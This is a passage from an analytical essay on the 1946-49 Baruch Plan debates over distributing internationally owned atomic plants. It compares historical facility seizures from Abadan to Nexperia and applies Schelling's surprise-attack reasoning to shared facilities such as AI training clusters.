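Soviet-bloc delegates also expected always to be in the minority. Gromyko told the Security Council in June 1948 that the Baruch Plan would create a sort of international trust for atomic energy under the control of American monopolies. The Czechoslovak delegate, Clementis, made a similar argument in 1949 about a "super-trust" that would own all atomic resources and the means of production. Earlier in the same Assembly meeting, Hickerson had said that 48 nations supported the plan and that one country could not frustrate them indefinitely. His remark was unlikely to reassure a government that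 complained it would be outvoted.

Quotas written into the treaty, which the Authority could not change, would have kept a hostile majority on its board from taking plants away from Soviet territory. But the board would still have run the plants there and made many other decisions about them. Sweden's delegate, Sandler, who thought the majority plan rested on sound principles, told the Assembly committee in 1948 that the treaty needed safeguards for countries that feared being in a permanent minority.

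The longest-running dispute was over whether prohibition or control should come first. Gromyko argued that control made no sense until nations had agreed on its purpose, which could only be to prohibit atomic weapons. Opponents said that a state might break a prohibition without controls. He replied that a state might break any treaty, yet nations still signed them. By late 1948 the Soviet position had changed, and Soviet delegates proposed that conventions on prohibition and on control enter into force simultaneously.

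Western delegates objected that a prohibition could be written in a few articles while a control system would take years to build, so the prohibition would take effect long before the controls even if both conventions started on the same day. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, said that states with atomic weapons needed protection before they would give them up. Hickerson argued that a plan without effective control was worse than none, because it would let an aggressor gain an early military advantage. When the Soviet delegate said that his country was using atomic explosives to blow up mountains, Hickerson answered that it could use the same explosives on cities at any time.

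The Soviet government applied this order of priorities to quotas as well. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, includes a November 1948 draft directive to the Soviet delegation. According to the collection's summary, the Soviet position was that a quota would be useless unless states also prohibited atomic weapons. The collection also notes that Molotov and Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet refusals are therefore poor evidence about the merits of quotas, since Moscow might have rejected a well-designed distribution too.

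### Still unsettled in 1948 and 1949

In its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948), the commission said it had reached an impasse and could not prepare a draft treaty. That June, nine Security Council members voted for an American resolution on the commission's work, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, according to a note in records published by the U.S. State Department. The Council then sent the commission's three reports to the General Assembly, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

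When the Assembly took up the matter in October, Sandler told the committee that nobody had yet solved some very important questions. His first examples were the geographical location of plants and the distribution of quotas. He had no obvious motive to exaggerate the gap, since Sweden had not sat on the commission and he favored its plan. He suggested that negotiators could settle some questions only by drafting the treaty, which the commission had never done. The only text available was the Soviet convention on prohibition, which did not need quotas.

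His statement is good evidence that two years of work had produced a principle but no numbers. It is weaker evidence that agreement on the numbers was impossible, because the talks had failed over ownership, inspection and prohibition before anyone had to bargain seriously about which country would get which plant. None of this shows whether a balanced distribution would have discouraged seizure, because the Authority was never created and had no plants for a government to seize.

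The Assembly approved the majority plan in November 1948 and asked the commission's six permanent members to look for a basis for agreement. They began meeting in August 1949. The United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) prints the working list of essential points that Cadogan read to them. The first heading includes a provision that production and other dangerous facilities "should be distributed in accordance with quotas and provision laid down in the treaty". The provision gives no quantities and names no countries. This was about as far as the idea had come after three years, and the list did not repeat the 1947 wording about seizure.

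The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, wanted to begin with prohibition, which was fourth on the list, arguing that without it there would be no need for control. The others agreed to take it up at the next meeting. The talks stopped that November. By then the Soviet Union had its own plants and had tested a weapon, so a treaty that set locations for the Authority's plants would also have had to deal with two national programs. The American lead, which had made the transition so contentious, was already shrinking without a treaty.

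## Facilities that states have seized

The Authority proposed in 1946 never came into being, so evidence about seizure has to come from other property. The six cases here concern an oil refinery, a canal, a stock of reactor fuel, the equipment at a reactor construction site, a fleet of airliners and a chip company. Each account covers, in order, who owned the property, what warning there was, how soon the host state could use the property, what outsiders withheld, how they responded and how the case ended. Some cases fit the 1946 problem better than others. Only the construction equipment belonged to an international body, and the reactor fuel belonged to the host state, subject to international inspection.

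### Abadan, 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held most of the shares, owned the refinery at Abadan in southwestern Iran. FCDO Historians' *What the Butler saw* (2022), a post from the British foreign ministry, describes it as Britain's biggest overseas asset.

The company had warning of the seizure. On 7 March 1951 an assassin killed Iran's prime minister, General Razmara, who had supported a new agreement with the company. A week later the British government told its ambassador to warn the Iranian government that it could not set aside the existing agreement, valid until 1993, on its own. This chronology comes from The Mossadegh Project's reprint of *The Annual Register*, a British yearbook. The law nationalizing the oil industry followed on 20 March.

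Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, wanted the British technicians to stay and work for the new National Iranian Oil Company, but months of talks failed. By the British company's account, reprinted as The Mossadegh Project's *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*, the Iranian delegates rejected an early offer within half an hour. Most of the British staff left in August, according to Norouzi (2026) in *Text of Premier Mossadegh's Order (Sept. 1951)*. On 12 September Mossadegh gave the 300 or so who remained 15 days to join the Iranian company or be expelled. The last 322 of 3,500 British oilmen left on a British cruiser, and Time's *Darkness in Abadan* described a night sky without the usual gas flares.

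Britain's withdrawal from Abadan was as much its own decision as an expulsion by Iran. In a secret 1962 study, *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, the Foreign Office historian Rohan Butler called the closure and withdrawal a British decision taken under Iranian pressure, and one of the heaviest decisions since the Second World War.

Outsiders stopped buying Iran's oil as well as withdrawing their staff. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and the big Western oil firms, which controlled most of the world's tankers, stayed away. Iranian engineers kept part of the refinery running for the home market, but exports almost stopped. This suggests that losing buyers did more damage than losing technicians, although the two happened too close together to separate their effects cleanly. Buyers could manage without Iranian oil because Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq pumped more.

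Britain also took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. A court in Aden, then a British colony, awarded Anglo-Iranian a cargo of Iranian oil in January 1953, but courts in Italy and Japan refused similar claims. The lawsuits made buying the oil risky but did not recover the refinery. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow Mossadegh. Historians broadly agree on how they did it, according to *The Collapse Narrative* (2019), partly because the New York Times published an internal CIA history in 2000. A year after the coup, a consortium of Western companies took over running the industry, with Anglo-Iranian holding 40 percent and Iran keeping formal ownership.

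### Suez, 1956

The Suez Canal Company was a private company based in Paris, with the British government as its largest shareholder. Egypt was already sovereign over the canal, and the company's concession was due to end in 1968. The owners had almost no warning that Egypt would nationalize the company. *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)* recounts that President Nasser announced the nationalization to a crowd of 100,000 in Alexandria on 26 July 1956, shortly after the United States and Britain had withdrawn their pledge to help pay for a dam near Aswan.

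Egypt could use the canal at once, since ships were already moving through it. The company then tried to stop the traffic by encouraging the pilots who steered ships through the narrow channel to quit. Most of the foreign pilots left in mid-September. Time's *Under New Management* counted only seven available pilots, three Egyptians and four Greeks, qualified by the old company's standards to handle big ships. One of the Egyptians was steering a ship that still had volatile gas on board, and its propellers were churning up mud as they turned within inches of the bottom.

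Egypt replaced the pilots by lowering the standard and recruiting abroad. Time's *Nasser Reacts* reported that Egypt planned to put sixty more Egyptians to work after only a month's training, and that foreign pilots had arrived, including 15 from the Soviet Union and four from Yugoslavia. The article, written in the first days, also noted that the experienced pilots were working for days without relief and that nobody knew how long they could keep it up, but this worry turned out to be misplaced.

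Users also withheld tolls from Egypt, with about 60 percent still going to the old company's accounts in London and Paris or to blocked accounts elsewhere. Insurers raised their rates, but ships kept coming. American ships paid under protest and accounted for most of the tolls Egypt did collect.

At the end of October, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. The canal had stayed open for about six weeks without the old pilots, but the fighting shut it. In a reference article, EBSCO blames the three attackers for the closure, although Egypt sank many of the ships that blocked the channel. According to *Egypt begins to reopen the Suez Canal after crisis* (2010), Egyptian and United Nations workers then needed weeks to clear enough wreckage for larger ships to pass. The attackers withdrew and Egypt kept the canal. In 1958, after the World Bank mediated, Egypt agreed to compensate the company's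 shareholders.

Customers' options seem to explain more of the difference between the two cases than the fact that refineries are harder to run than canals. A tanker owner who avoided Abadan could load in Kuwait, while one who avoided Suez had to sail around Africa. Egypt also found other countries willing to send skilled people, whereas nobody with a large tanker fleet helped Iran. British officials were interested enough in these episodes to commission Butler's study as an experiment in using history for everyday policy work, as Beck (2006) explains in *The Lessons of Abadan and Suez for British Foreign Policymakers*.

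A host that wanted a training cluster for its own research would not need customers. A boycott, the measure that hurt Iran most, would therefore do little, and the owners would have to rely on withholding staff, parts or control of the chips.

### Iraq's reactor fuel, 1990

Iraq had bought research reactors and highly enriched uranium fuel from France and the Soviet Union. It owned the fuel but had agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The case is therefore a diversion and not a seizure in the strict sense. It is still relevant to shared facilities because the host had physical control of dangerous material that it had promised not to use for weapons.

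In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait and, expecting an American-led response, ordered a crash program to turn the fuel into a bomb. NTI, an American nonprofit that tracks weapons programs, gives the program's codename as Project 601. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* lists almost 14 kilograms of fresh Soviet-supplied fuel, 11.9 kilograms of lightly irradiated French-supplied fuel and almost half a kilogram of fresh French fuel. The total of about 26 kilograms is close to the 25 or so that the IAEA later thought Iraq could have extracted. The Council gives the Soviet fuel as only 50 percent enriched, which would explain why Iraq planned to enrich some of the material further.

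Outsiders had no warning. The IAEA inspected the fuel at the Tuwaitha research center twice a year, according to Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's inspection team for Iraq. Inspectors made a routine visit in November 1990, three months after the order, and Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert the fuel after that visit. Iraq could then have expected about six months before the next inspection.

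Estimates of how long the bomb would have taken are fairly consistent. The IAEA thought the program could have produced results by the end of 1991. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* says it would have yielded one or two weapons, no sooner than 1991. That is about a year after the November visit, similar to the "year or more" in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* and the 12 months that Baruch gave the UN delegates. The similarity is not very meaningful, because Iraq was trying to make only one or two bombs from fuel it already had.

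The case more seriously undermines the consultants' assumption that a seizure would be an immediate and unmistakable signal. If Iraq had let inspectors in, they might have discovered the missing fuel at the next inspection, perhaps in May 1991, leaving other states about half of the year to respond.

Trade sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait could not take back fuel that was already in Iraq. The war that began in January 1991 interrupted the crash program, but the coalition was fighting over Kuwait and didn't know the program existed. Outsiders learned of it through the much stronger inspection rights that the UN Security Council imposed afterward, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The highly enriched uranium was then removed from the country. Under the original safeguards agreement, inspectors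 could count the fuel but could not stop Iraq from using it.

### The reactor site in North Korea, 2003 to 2006

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) is the closest in this group to the Authority of 1946. The United States, South Korea and Japan led this international consortium, and the European Union joined later. Under a 1994 agreement meant to halt North Korea's nuclear program, KEDO was to build two 1,000-megawatt power reactors at Kumho, on North Korea's east coast. South Korea lent it most of the money. According to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*, North Korea would have owned the finished reactors and paid for them over 20 years. Until then, the equipment belonged to KEDO and its contractors.

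The owners had years of warning before the seizure. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and KEDO's board stopped fuel oil deliveries to the country. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to make nuclear weapons. KEDO suspended construction from 1 December 2003 and extended the suspension a year later.

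As the project stalled, North Korea announced that it would keep the equipment and technical documents at the site unless the United States paid a penalty, according to Fox News' *N. Korea Politicking on Nuke Program Bid*. After negotiating, KEDO recorded in a memorandum that its agreements with North Korea remained in force during the suspension, including the rules on entry and stay that protected its workers. Return of the equipment remained "under discussion". The last workers left on 8 January 2006. They numbered 57 according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* and 80 according to Brookings (2006). The agreements got the workers out safely, but North Korea kept equipment worth about $44.5 million.

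That sum was about 1 percent of the project's estimated cost of $4.6 billion. KEDO ended the project on 31 May 2006, when the reactors were 34.5 percent complete and the reactor parts it had ordered were still outside North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* reports that the South Korean utility KEPCO, the main contractor, was to take over those parts and in return pay the costs of liquidation. North Korea gained trucks, cranes and a building site. The site was still abandoned in satellite images from April 2021, according to CSIS's *Sharp Focus*.

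Neither side has paid the other. KEDO demanded payment for its losses, and in 2011 North Korea replied that it was the one entitled to compensation, a claim that a South Korean official called nonsense (The Korea Times, 2011). By then South Korea's government still owed 1.3 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) that it had borrowed for the project, and more than 900 billion won in interest on the bonds it had issued to cover the debt. In August 2026 KEDO's website still stated that the organization would exist as long as it needed to settle its obligations.

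The order of deliveries limited the loss. When relations broke down, KEDO had not yet sent the parts that would have made Kumho useful, and it could keep them because the project was unfinished. Owners of a shared cluster could also ship chips in stages, but this would protect them only until the last shipment.

### Airliners in Russia, 2022

Russian airlines flew hundreds of aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The rating agency KBRA, in *Seized but Not Lost*, values the aircraft that Russia kept at about $10 billion. A London court has examined 147 of them, leaving a detailed, almost day-by-day record of how the Russian state took control.

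Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Western governments immediately restricted the supply of aircraft to Russia, according to the judgment in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025). On 26 February the Irish company AerCap, the largest lessor in the case, asked most of its Russian customers to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland. The next day, reports emerged that Russia's prosecutor general had warned that helping a foreign state or organization against Russian security could be treason.

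The Russian authorities then acted in small steps. On 2 March the aviation agency ordered airlines to report any requests from lessors to return aircraft. On 4 March regional officials told airlines to apply for Russian registration of foreign-registered aircraft. The next day the agency recommended ending most international flights, because foreign authorities might detain the planes. A decree on 8 March allowed export bans, and the ban on exporting aircraft took effect on 10 March, two weeks after the invasion began. From 23 March Russia could register the planes without their owners' consent.

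During the two weeks, the lessors recovered planes that happened to be in Turkey, Taiwan, Mexico and Egypt. They failed to recover others, including one whose lease the lessor DAE had terminated, which flew to Hong Kong on 8 March and was back in Russia on the day the ban began. Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said that the country had lost 78 of its 1,367 aircraft, mostly because foreign authorities had held them during flights abroad. AerCap (2026) says in its annual report that it recovered only a small minority of its assets.

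Russia could use the planes immediately, because its airlines were already flying them with their own crews on domestic routes. Savelyev later said the airlines carried 95 million passengers in 2022, down from 111 million in 2021. The government paid airlines 174 billion roubles in support. It based most of this on distance flown, because it feared that airlines would otherwise take the money and park the aircraft.

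Outsiders withheld spare parts, maintenance, insurance and certification, which wore the fleet down slowly but did not ground it. Bermuda, where many of the planes were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates on 12 March. In a June 2022 plan, the Russian government still expected at least 70 percent of the foreign fleet to remain in operation until the end of 2025. In September 2022, President Putin asked how long Russia could keep flying the planes, "one year, two, three?"

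The owners turned mostly to their insurers, who disagreed about the cause of the loss. Most of the lessors' policies covered ordinary losses separately from war risks, which included seizure by a government. Some insurers said that the airlines had made a commercial decision to keep the planes, and others blamed the Russian state. In March 2022 Savelyev told Russian legislators that "we took someone else's property", but in June he said that Russia had not expropriated anything, since its airlines were paying their rent in roubles into special accounts. According to the High Court's summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the judge decided in June 2025, after a five-month trial, that the state had caused the loss and that it had happened on 10 March 2022.

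It took more than three years to establish officially who had seized the planes and when. Western governments knew without a court ruling that the planes were gone. But if a treaty allowed punishment or counter-seizure only after a finding of seizure, a host would have good reason to do as Russia did and send telegrams and recommendations before issuing a formal ban.

The owners did much better financially than they did at recovering their aircraft. AerCap took a net charge of $2.7 billion in 2022, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case*. It received about $1.3 billion in 2023 from settlements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurer, and about $1.2 billion in 2025 after the London judgment. AerCap (2026) put its total recoveries since 2023 at about $3 billion, slightly more than the charge. The judge's finding that the state was responsible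 probably cost the company money, because its war-risk cover was limited to $1.2 billion.

Insurers, reinsurers and lessors are still disputing who should bear the loss. Some insurers want to appeal, and AerCap might have to repay up to $1.2 billion plus interest. Two of the insurers, Chubb and Fidelis, went to court to recover what they had paid, but lost in May 2026, as Corry (2026) reports in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*. In another trial, over claims under insurance that the airlines had arranged, the reinsurers argue that Russian law bars the lessors from claiming directly, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

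Compensation can fully cover a leasing company's loss of an airliner because the airliner's value to the company is almost entirely financial. But states that lost a frontier training cluster to a rival could collect its full insured value and still be in the position they had built it to avoid.

### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers and other manufacturers use in enormous numbers. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The Netherlands and China each had part of the business on their soil.

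On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used an emergency law from 1952 to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that Europe would lose technology and production capacity. The government did not announce the order until 12 October. Meanwhile a company court in Amsterdam, acting on a petition from Nexperia's own executives, suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The minister's order alone was closer to regulation, since Wingtech kept its title and Nexperia went on operating, but the court's measures came closer to seizure because they took away Wingtech's control.

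The Dutch side gained control of the headquarters and the European factories, but it could not run the whole business from there because most of the chips Nexperia produced in Europe went to Dongguan in southern China for packaging, the last stage before sale. On 4 October the Chinese government barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. Carmakers on several continents soon warned of shortages, and some cut production. In late October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending Dongguan the silicon wafers it needed. China began to allow some exports again in November, and on 19 November the minister suspended his order, seven weeks after issuing it.

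The court's measures stayed in place, and each side has since used its own courts. In late summer 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

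In November the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in China, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reports. Penalties for disobeying can reach 300 million euros. Wingtech said that the ruling had no legal effect in China and that it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to break up the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

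Among these cases, China's export ban is the clearest example of another state using a facility on its own soil to respond to a seizure, and it worked within weeks. Each side held a different stage of one production line, rather than the matching plants the consultants proposed, so either could stop the other. This arrangement gives the owners a quicker and less violent response than building bombs in a matching plant. But any dispute stops production for everyone, including customers who aren't involved, and a host can escape the constraint by building the missing stage itself.

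### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. This was not a seizure in the sense used here, because the plant belonged to Ukraine's state nuclear company and Russia was an invader, not the host. Russia later declared the plant its property, and the reactors stopped generating power in September 2022.

Under the 1946 test, a plant in a country that a stronger neighbor could quickly occupy might count toward the neighbor's share, however loyal the host is. A plan that spread shared facilities evenly over the map, without considering which borders could be defended, might therefore give an aggressor more than its quota.

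### The cases compared

| Case | Owner | Warning | Host's use | Outsiders withheld | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abadan, 1951 | British oil company | Weeks | Mostly the home market | Staff, tankers, buyers | Coup; Western firms returned |
| Suez, 1956 | Paris-based company | Almost none | Immediate | Pilots, most tolls | Egypt kept it and paid |
| Iraq, 1990 | Iraq, under inspection | None | About a year, as planned | Trade, but not the fuel | War; fuel removed |
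| Kumho, 2003–06 | KEDO | Years | Building equipment only | Reactor parts | No payment by either side |
| Airliners, 2022 | Foreign lessors | Two weeks | Immediate | Parts, service, insurance | Russia kept most; insurers paid |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Wingtech | Little | Part of the business | Packaged chips | Still in the courts |

These six cases cannot be used to estimate rates, such as how often hosts seize facilities. Abadan and Suez are included because they support opposite conclusions, and the other four because they involve nuclear material or advanced technology. The list also omits every host that considered a seizure and decided against it, so if spreading facilities does deter seizure, the list would miss every case in which it worked.

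The cases also do not test the 1946 remedy, because none of the owners had put matching facilities in other countries to make a seizure pointless. The oil companies came nearest, since their fields in Kuwait and elsewhere made Iran's seizure much less profitable. But they had developed those fields to sell oil, and the spare supply hurt Iran only because Iran needed customers. AerCap's planes are spread around the world, which helped the company survive its losses in Russia but did not discourage Russia from keeping the planes it held.

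Urenco, the company through which Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have enriched uranium since the 1970s, may be a better test of geographic balancing. It has plants in all three countries, and none of the three governments has seized one. But they are close allies with little reason to try, so this record doesn't show whether matching plants would deter seizure between rivals.

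## Deterrence or a first strike

No group of rival states has ever hosted matching internationally owned plants, so there is no historical evidence of how they would behave. Strategic theory supports two conflicting predictions.

One argument, which follows the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, is that a host that seizes its site gains little, because its rivals have similar sites, and gives those rivals a reason to unite against it. On this view, a government that expects this outcome will leave the site alone.

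The other prediction is that the same distribution of plants could provoke a first strike. Spreading the plants across many countries gives every government several hosts to fear instead of one, and every host knows that its rivals could seize their own sites and use them against it. A seizure, or even a rumor of one, might then lead straight to an attack.

The number of such fears grows quickly as more states host sites. If only one of four rival states has a site, the other three fear it. If all four have sites, each fears the other three, which makes twelve fears. Suppose, for illustration, that each fear has a 4 percent chance of causing an attack over some period when there is one host, and that balance halves this to 2 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack still rises from about 12 percent to about 22 percent. Balance would have to cut each risk to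 around 1 percent to keep the total where it was. However, the comparison makes the arrangement with one host look better than it is, because the three states without sites would probably start secret programs, as the consultants expected.

### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known account of how fear alone might start a war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. In the version published as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

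Schelling pointed out that business partners can face a problem with the same payoff structure as a surprise attack. Each partner is a little tempted to run off with the joint assets and suspects that the others are too. States that jointly own reactors or data centers, with some of the property on each state's soil, are in almost exactly this position.

Schelling built a small model to test whether fear of attack reinforces itself. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if it suffers a surprise attack and 0 if both attack at once. Both sides prefer peace, so neither attacks if each is sure the other will not. He then added a chance, known to both, that each side will attack when it should not, perhaps through irrationality or by mistake. If this chance is 20 percent, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 percent, choosing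 peace is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

With these payoffs the limit is 50 percent. In general, if a successful surprise attack is worth h, peace survives as long as each side's chance of an unjustified attack is below 1 − h. If surprise were worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limit would fall to 20 percent.

Unlike in the burglar story, the fear of being feared adds nothing when both sides are below the limit, because each can see that neither has enough reason to strike. If even one side is over the limit, war is certain, because the other side then has to strike in self-defense, and the first side knows this and strikes too.

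Schelling found that the spiral returns under more realistic conditions. A nervous person doesn't calculate, and one person's visible nervousness makes the other more likely to shoot. An imperfect warning system, which may miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, can have the same effect on governments. A worried government may tell its officers to act on weaker evidence. It will then miss fewer real attacks but be more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if they agreed to require stronger evidence, but neither can reliably observe the other's instructions.

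Schelling argued that a player can gain by visibly giving up some of his ability to attack by surprise, because his opponent then has less reason to strike. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same logic, a rich host might benefit from paying for equipment that would let its poorer partners switch off a cluster on the host's soil.

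### A rule for striking first

A simpler rule shows how balance might affect the decision to strike. Suppose a state fears that a host will seize a site. Let p be the chance of seizure that the state believes in, L its loss from waiting if the seizure happens, and C the cost of striking the site first. C includes retaliation, the anger of other governments and, if the site is shared, the state's own stake in it. The state strikes first if

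p × L > C

This is a special case of Schelling's condition, which compares the loss from attacking in error with the loss from failing to attack. The special case assumes that a strike always works and that the loss from striking is the same whether or not the host was going to seize the site.

In an illustrative case, a state sees a 30 percent chance that the host will seize a facility. The state would lose 100 from a seizure and 20 from striking first, though nobody has measured the real values. Waiting carries an expected loss of 30, so the state strikes. If matching sites in other countries cut the loss from a seizure to 40, the expected loss from waiting falls to 12, and the state waits. The matching sites raise the chance of seizure at which a strike is worthwhile from 20 percent to 50 percent.

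| Case (illustrative) | p | L | Average loss averted by striking | C | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No balance | 30% | 100 | 30 | 20 | Strike |
| Balance | 30% | 40 | 12 | 20 | Wait |
| Balance, faster payoff | 30% | 80 | 24 | 20 | Strike |
| Balance, more suspicion | 60% | 40 | 24 | 20 | Strike |
| No balance, strike averts half the loss | 30% | 100 | 15 | 20 | Wait |

Balance no longer prevents a first strike if the host can benefit from a seized site quickly enough. The loss of 40 depends on other countries being able to use their own sites before the host gains much from the one it seized. If the host could use its site within days, the others might still be finding staff and passing emergency laws, and the loss might rise to 80. The average loss from waiting would then be 24, so the state would strike even though the sites were still equal. With these numbers, the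 state switches from waiting to striking when the loss passes about 67.

Speed also matters because the rule assumes that the state must strike now or never. If a seized plant needs a year to produce bombs, as the consultants believed, a state can wait to see whether the seizure happens and bomb the plant afterward. Its expected loss from waiting is then at most 30 percent of 20, or 6, compared with 20 from striking now. Striking early is never better as long as a later strike would work equally well and bring no greater losses. A first strike becomes tempting when delay would let the host move the stockpile, bring in air defenses or finish a weapon.

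The rule therefore supports the optimistic prediction when payoffs are slow and the pessimistic one when they are fast or suspicion is high. It also leaves out how the host might react to the threat of a strike. A host that expects one may seize its site early and move what it can, which would confirm its rivals' suspicion.

### Ambiguous signals

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* held that there could be no clearer sign of danger than interference with an international plant. On that view, p in the rule would stay near zero until a seizure and then jump to 100 percent.

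But interference covers much more than seizure. A host could hold up a shipment of parts, refuse a visa to the chief engineer, or cut a data center's power during a heat wave and blame the grid. Any of these could be ordinary friction or the start of a takeover. Treating every incident as a seizure would give the owners constant false alarms, but if they waited for soldiers in the control room, a patient host could already have most of the control. Schelling's warning system has this same trade-off, and no treaty wording would remove it.

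Emergency regulation is especially hard to judge because governments also use it for good reasons. A host might order a cluster's operator to stop a training run after a security breach, put its own officials in the building and renew the order every month. Russia also took over foreign airliners gradually in 2022.

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how long uncertainty can last when inspectors cannot get in. Iran owns its nuclear sites, so the case is about access, not seizure. Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025. According to Iran International, IAEA inspectors withdrew for safety reasons late that month, and Iran later suspended cooperation. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November 2026. By then the inspectors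 had been away for 17 months, longer than the year the consultants expected other nations to have after a seizure.

The agency has little information about what happened in the meantime. It is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

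A government that closes its nuclear sites to inspectors may be hiding a weapons program, or it may not want to reveal its remaining sites to countries that have bombed it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* notes that the war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged nuclear facilities again. An outside government might reasonably put the chance of a weapons program at 20 percent or at 60 percent, and under the rule the difference could decide whether it attacks.

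A host could also deny responsibility. If a cyberattack locked foreign operators out of a shared cluster, the culprit might be the host, a third state or a criminal group. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could make the attacker harder to identify by imitating another country's coding style and methods of operation.

Doubt about blame weakens the claim that a seizure would unite the host's opponents. Governments that would rather not act have a defensible reason to wait for more evidence, and in the balance test every host that stays neutral reduces the opponents' capacity. Delay also makes the owners' job harder. Schelling distinguished threats that stop an adversary from starting something from threats that make him stop or reverse it. To keep him from starting, it may be enough to block the road and let the other driver decide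 whether to crash. To make him stop or reverse, the threatener usually has to begin hurting him, often harming himself as well, and continue until he gives in. By the time everyone agrees that a slow takeover is a seizure, the owners can no longer prevent it and have to force the host to give the site back.

### What strikes destroy

Both predictions depend on outsiders being able to destroy a seized site. Three episodes give some evidence about this, although in each case the attackers bombed property that nobody had seized.

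On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq had not yet loaded fuel into it, so the attack did not spread radioactive material. Bombing a running reactor could have contaminated the surrounding area, which gave Israel a reason to act early. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The raid destroyed the reactor, but scholars still disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger secret program. The raid did not remove the French-supplied fuel that Iraq later included in its 1990 crash program.

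Iran's enrichment plants were a harder target. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025 but lacked bombs that could reach Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June in an operation involving 125 aircraft. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that only the United States owns the 30,000-pound bombs it used, and that experts believe no other conventional bomb could destroy the underground sites.

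Early accounts of the damage varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. An official told CNN that the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a setback of "maybe a few months", and other officials said the centrifuges, which enrich uranium, were largely intact. Both claims appear in the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The officials seem to have been wrong about the centrifuges. In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security, which had more time and the IAEA's reports to work with, concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled every centrifuge installed at the three sites.

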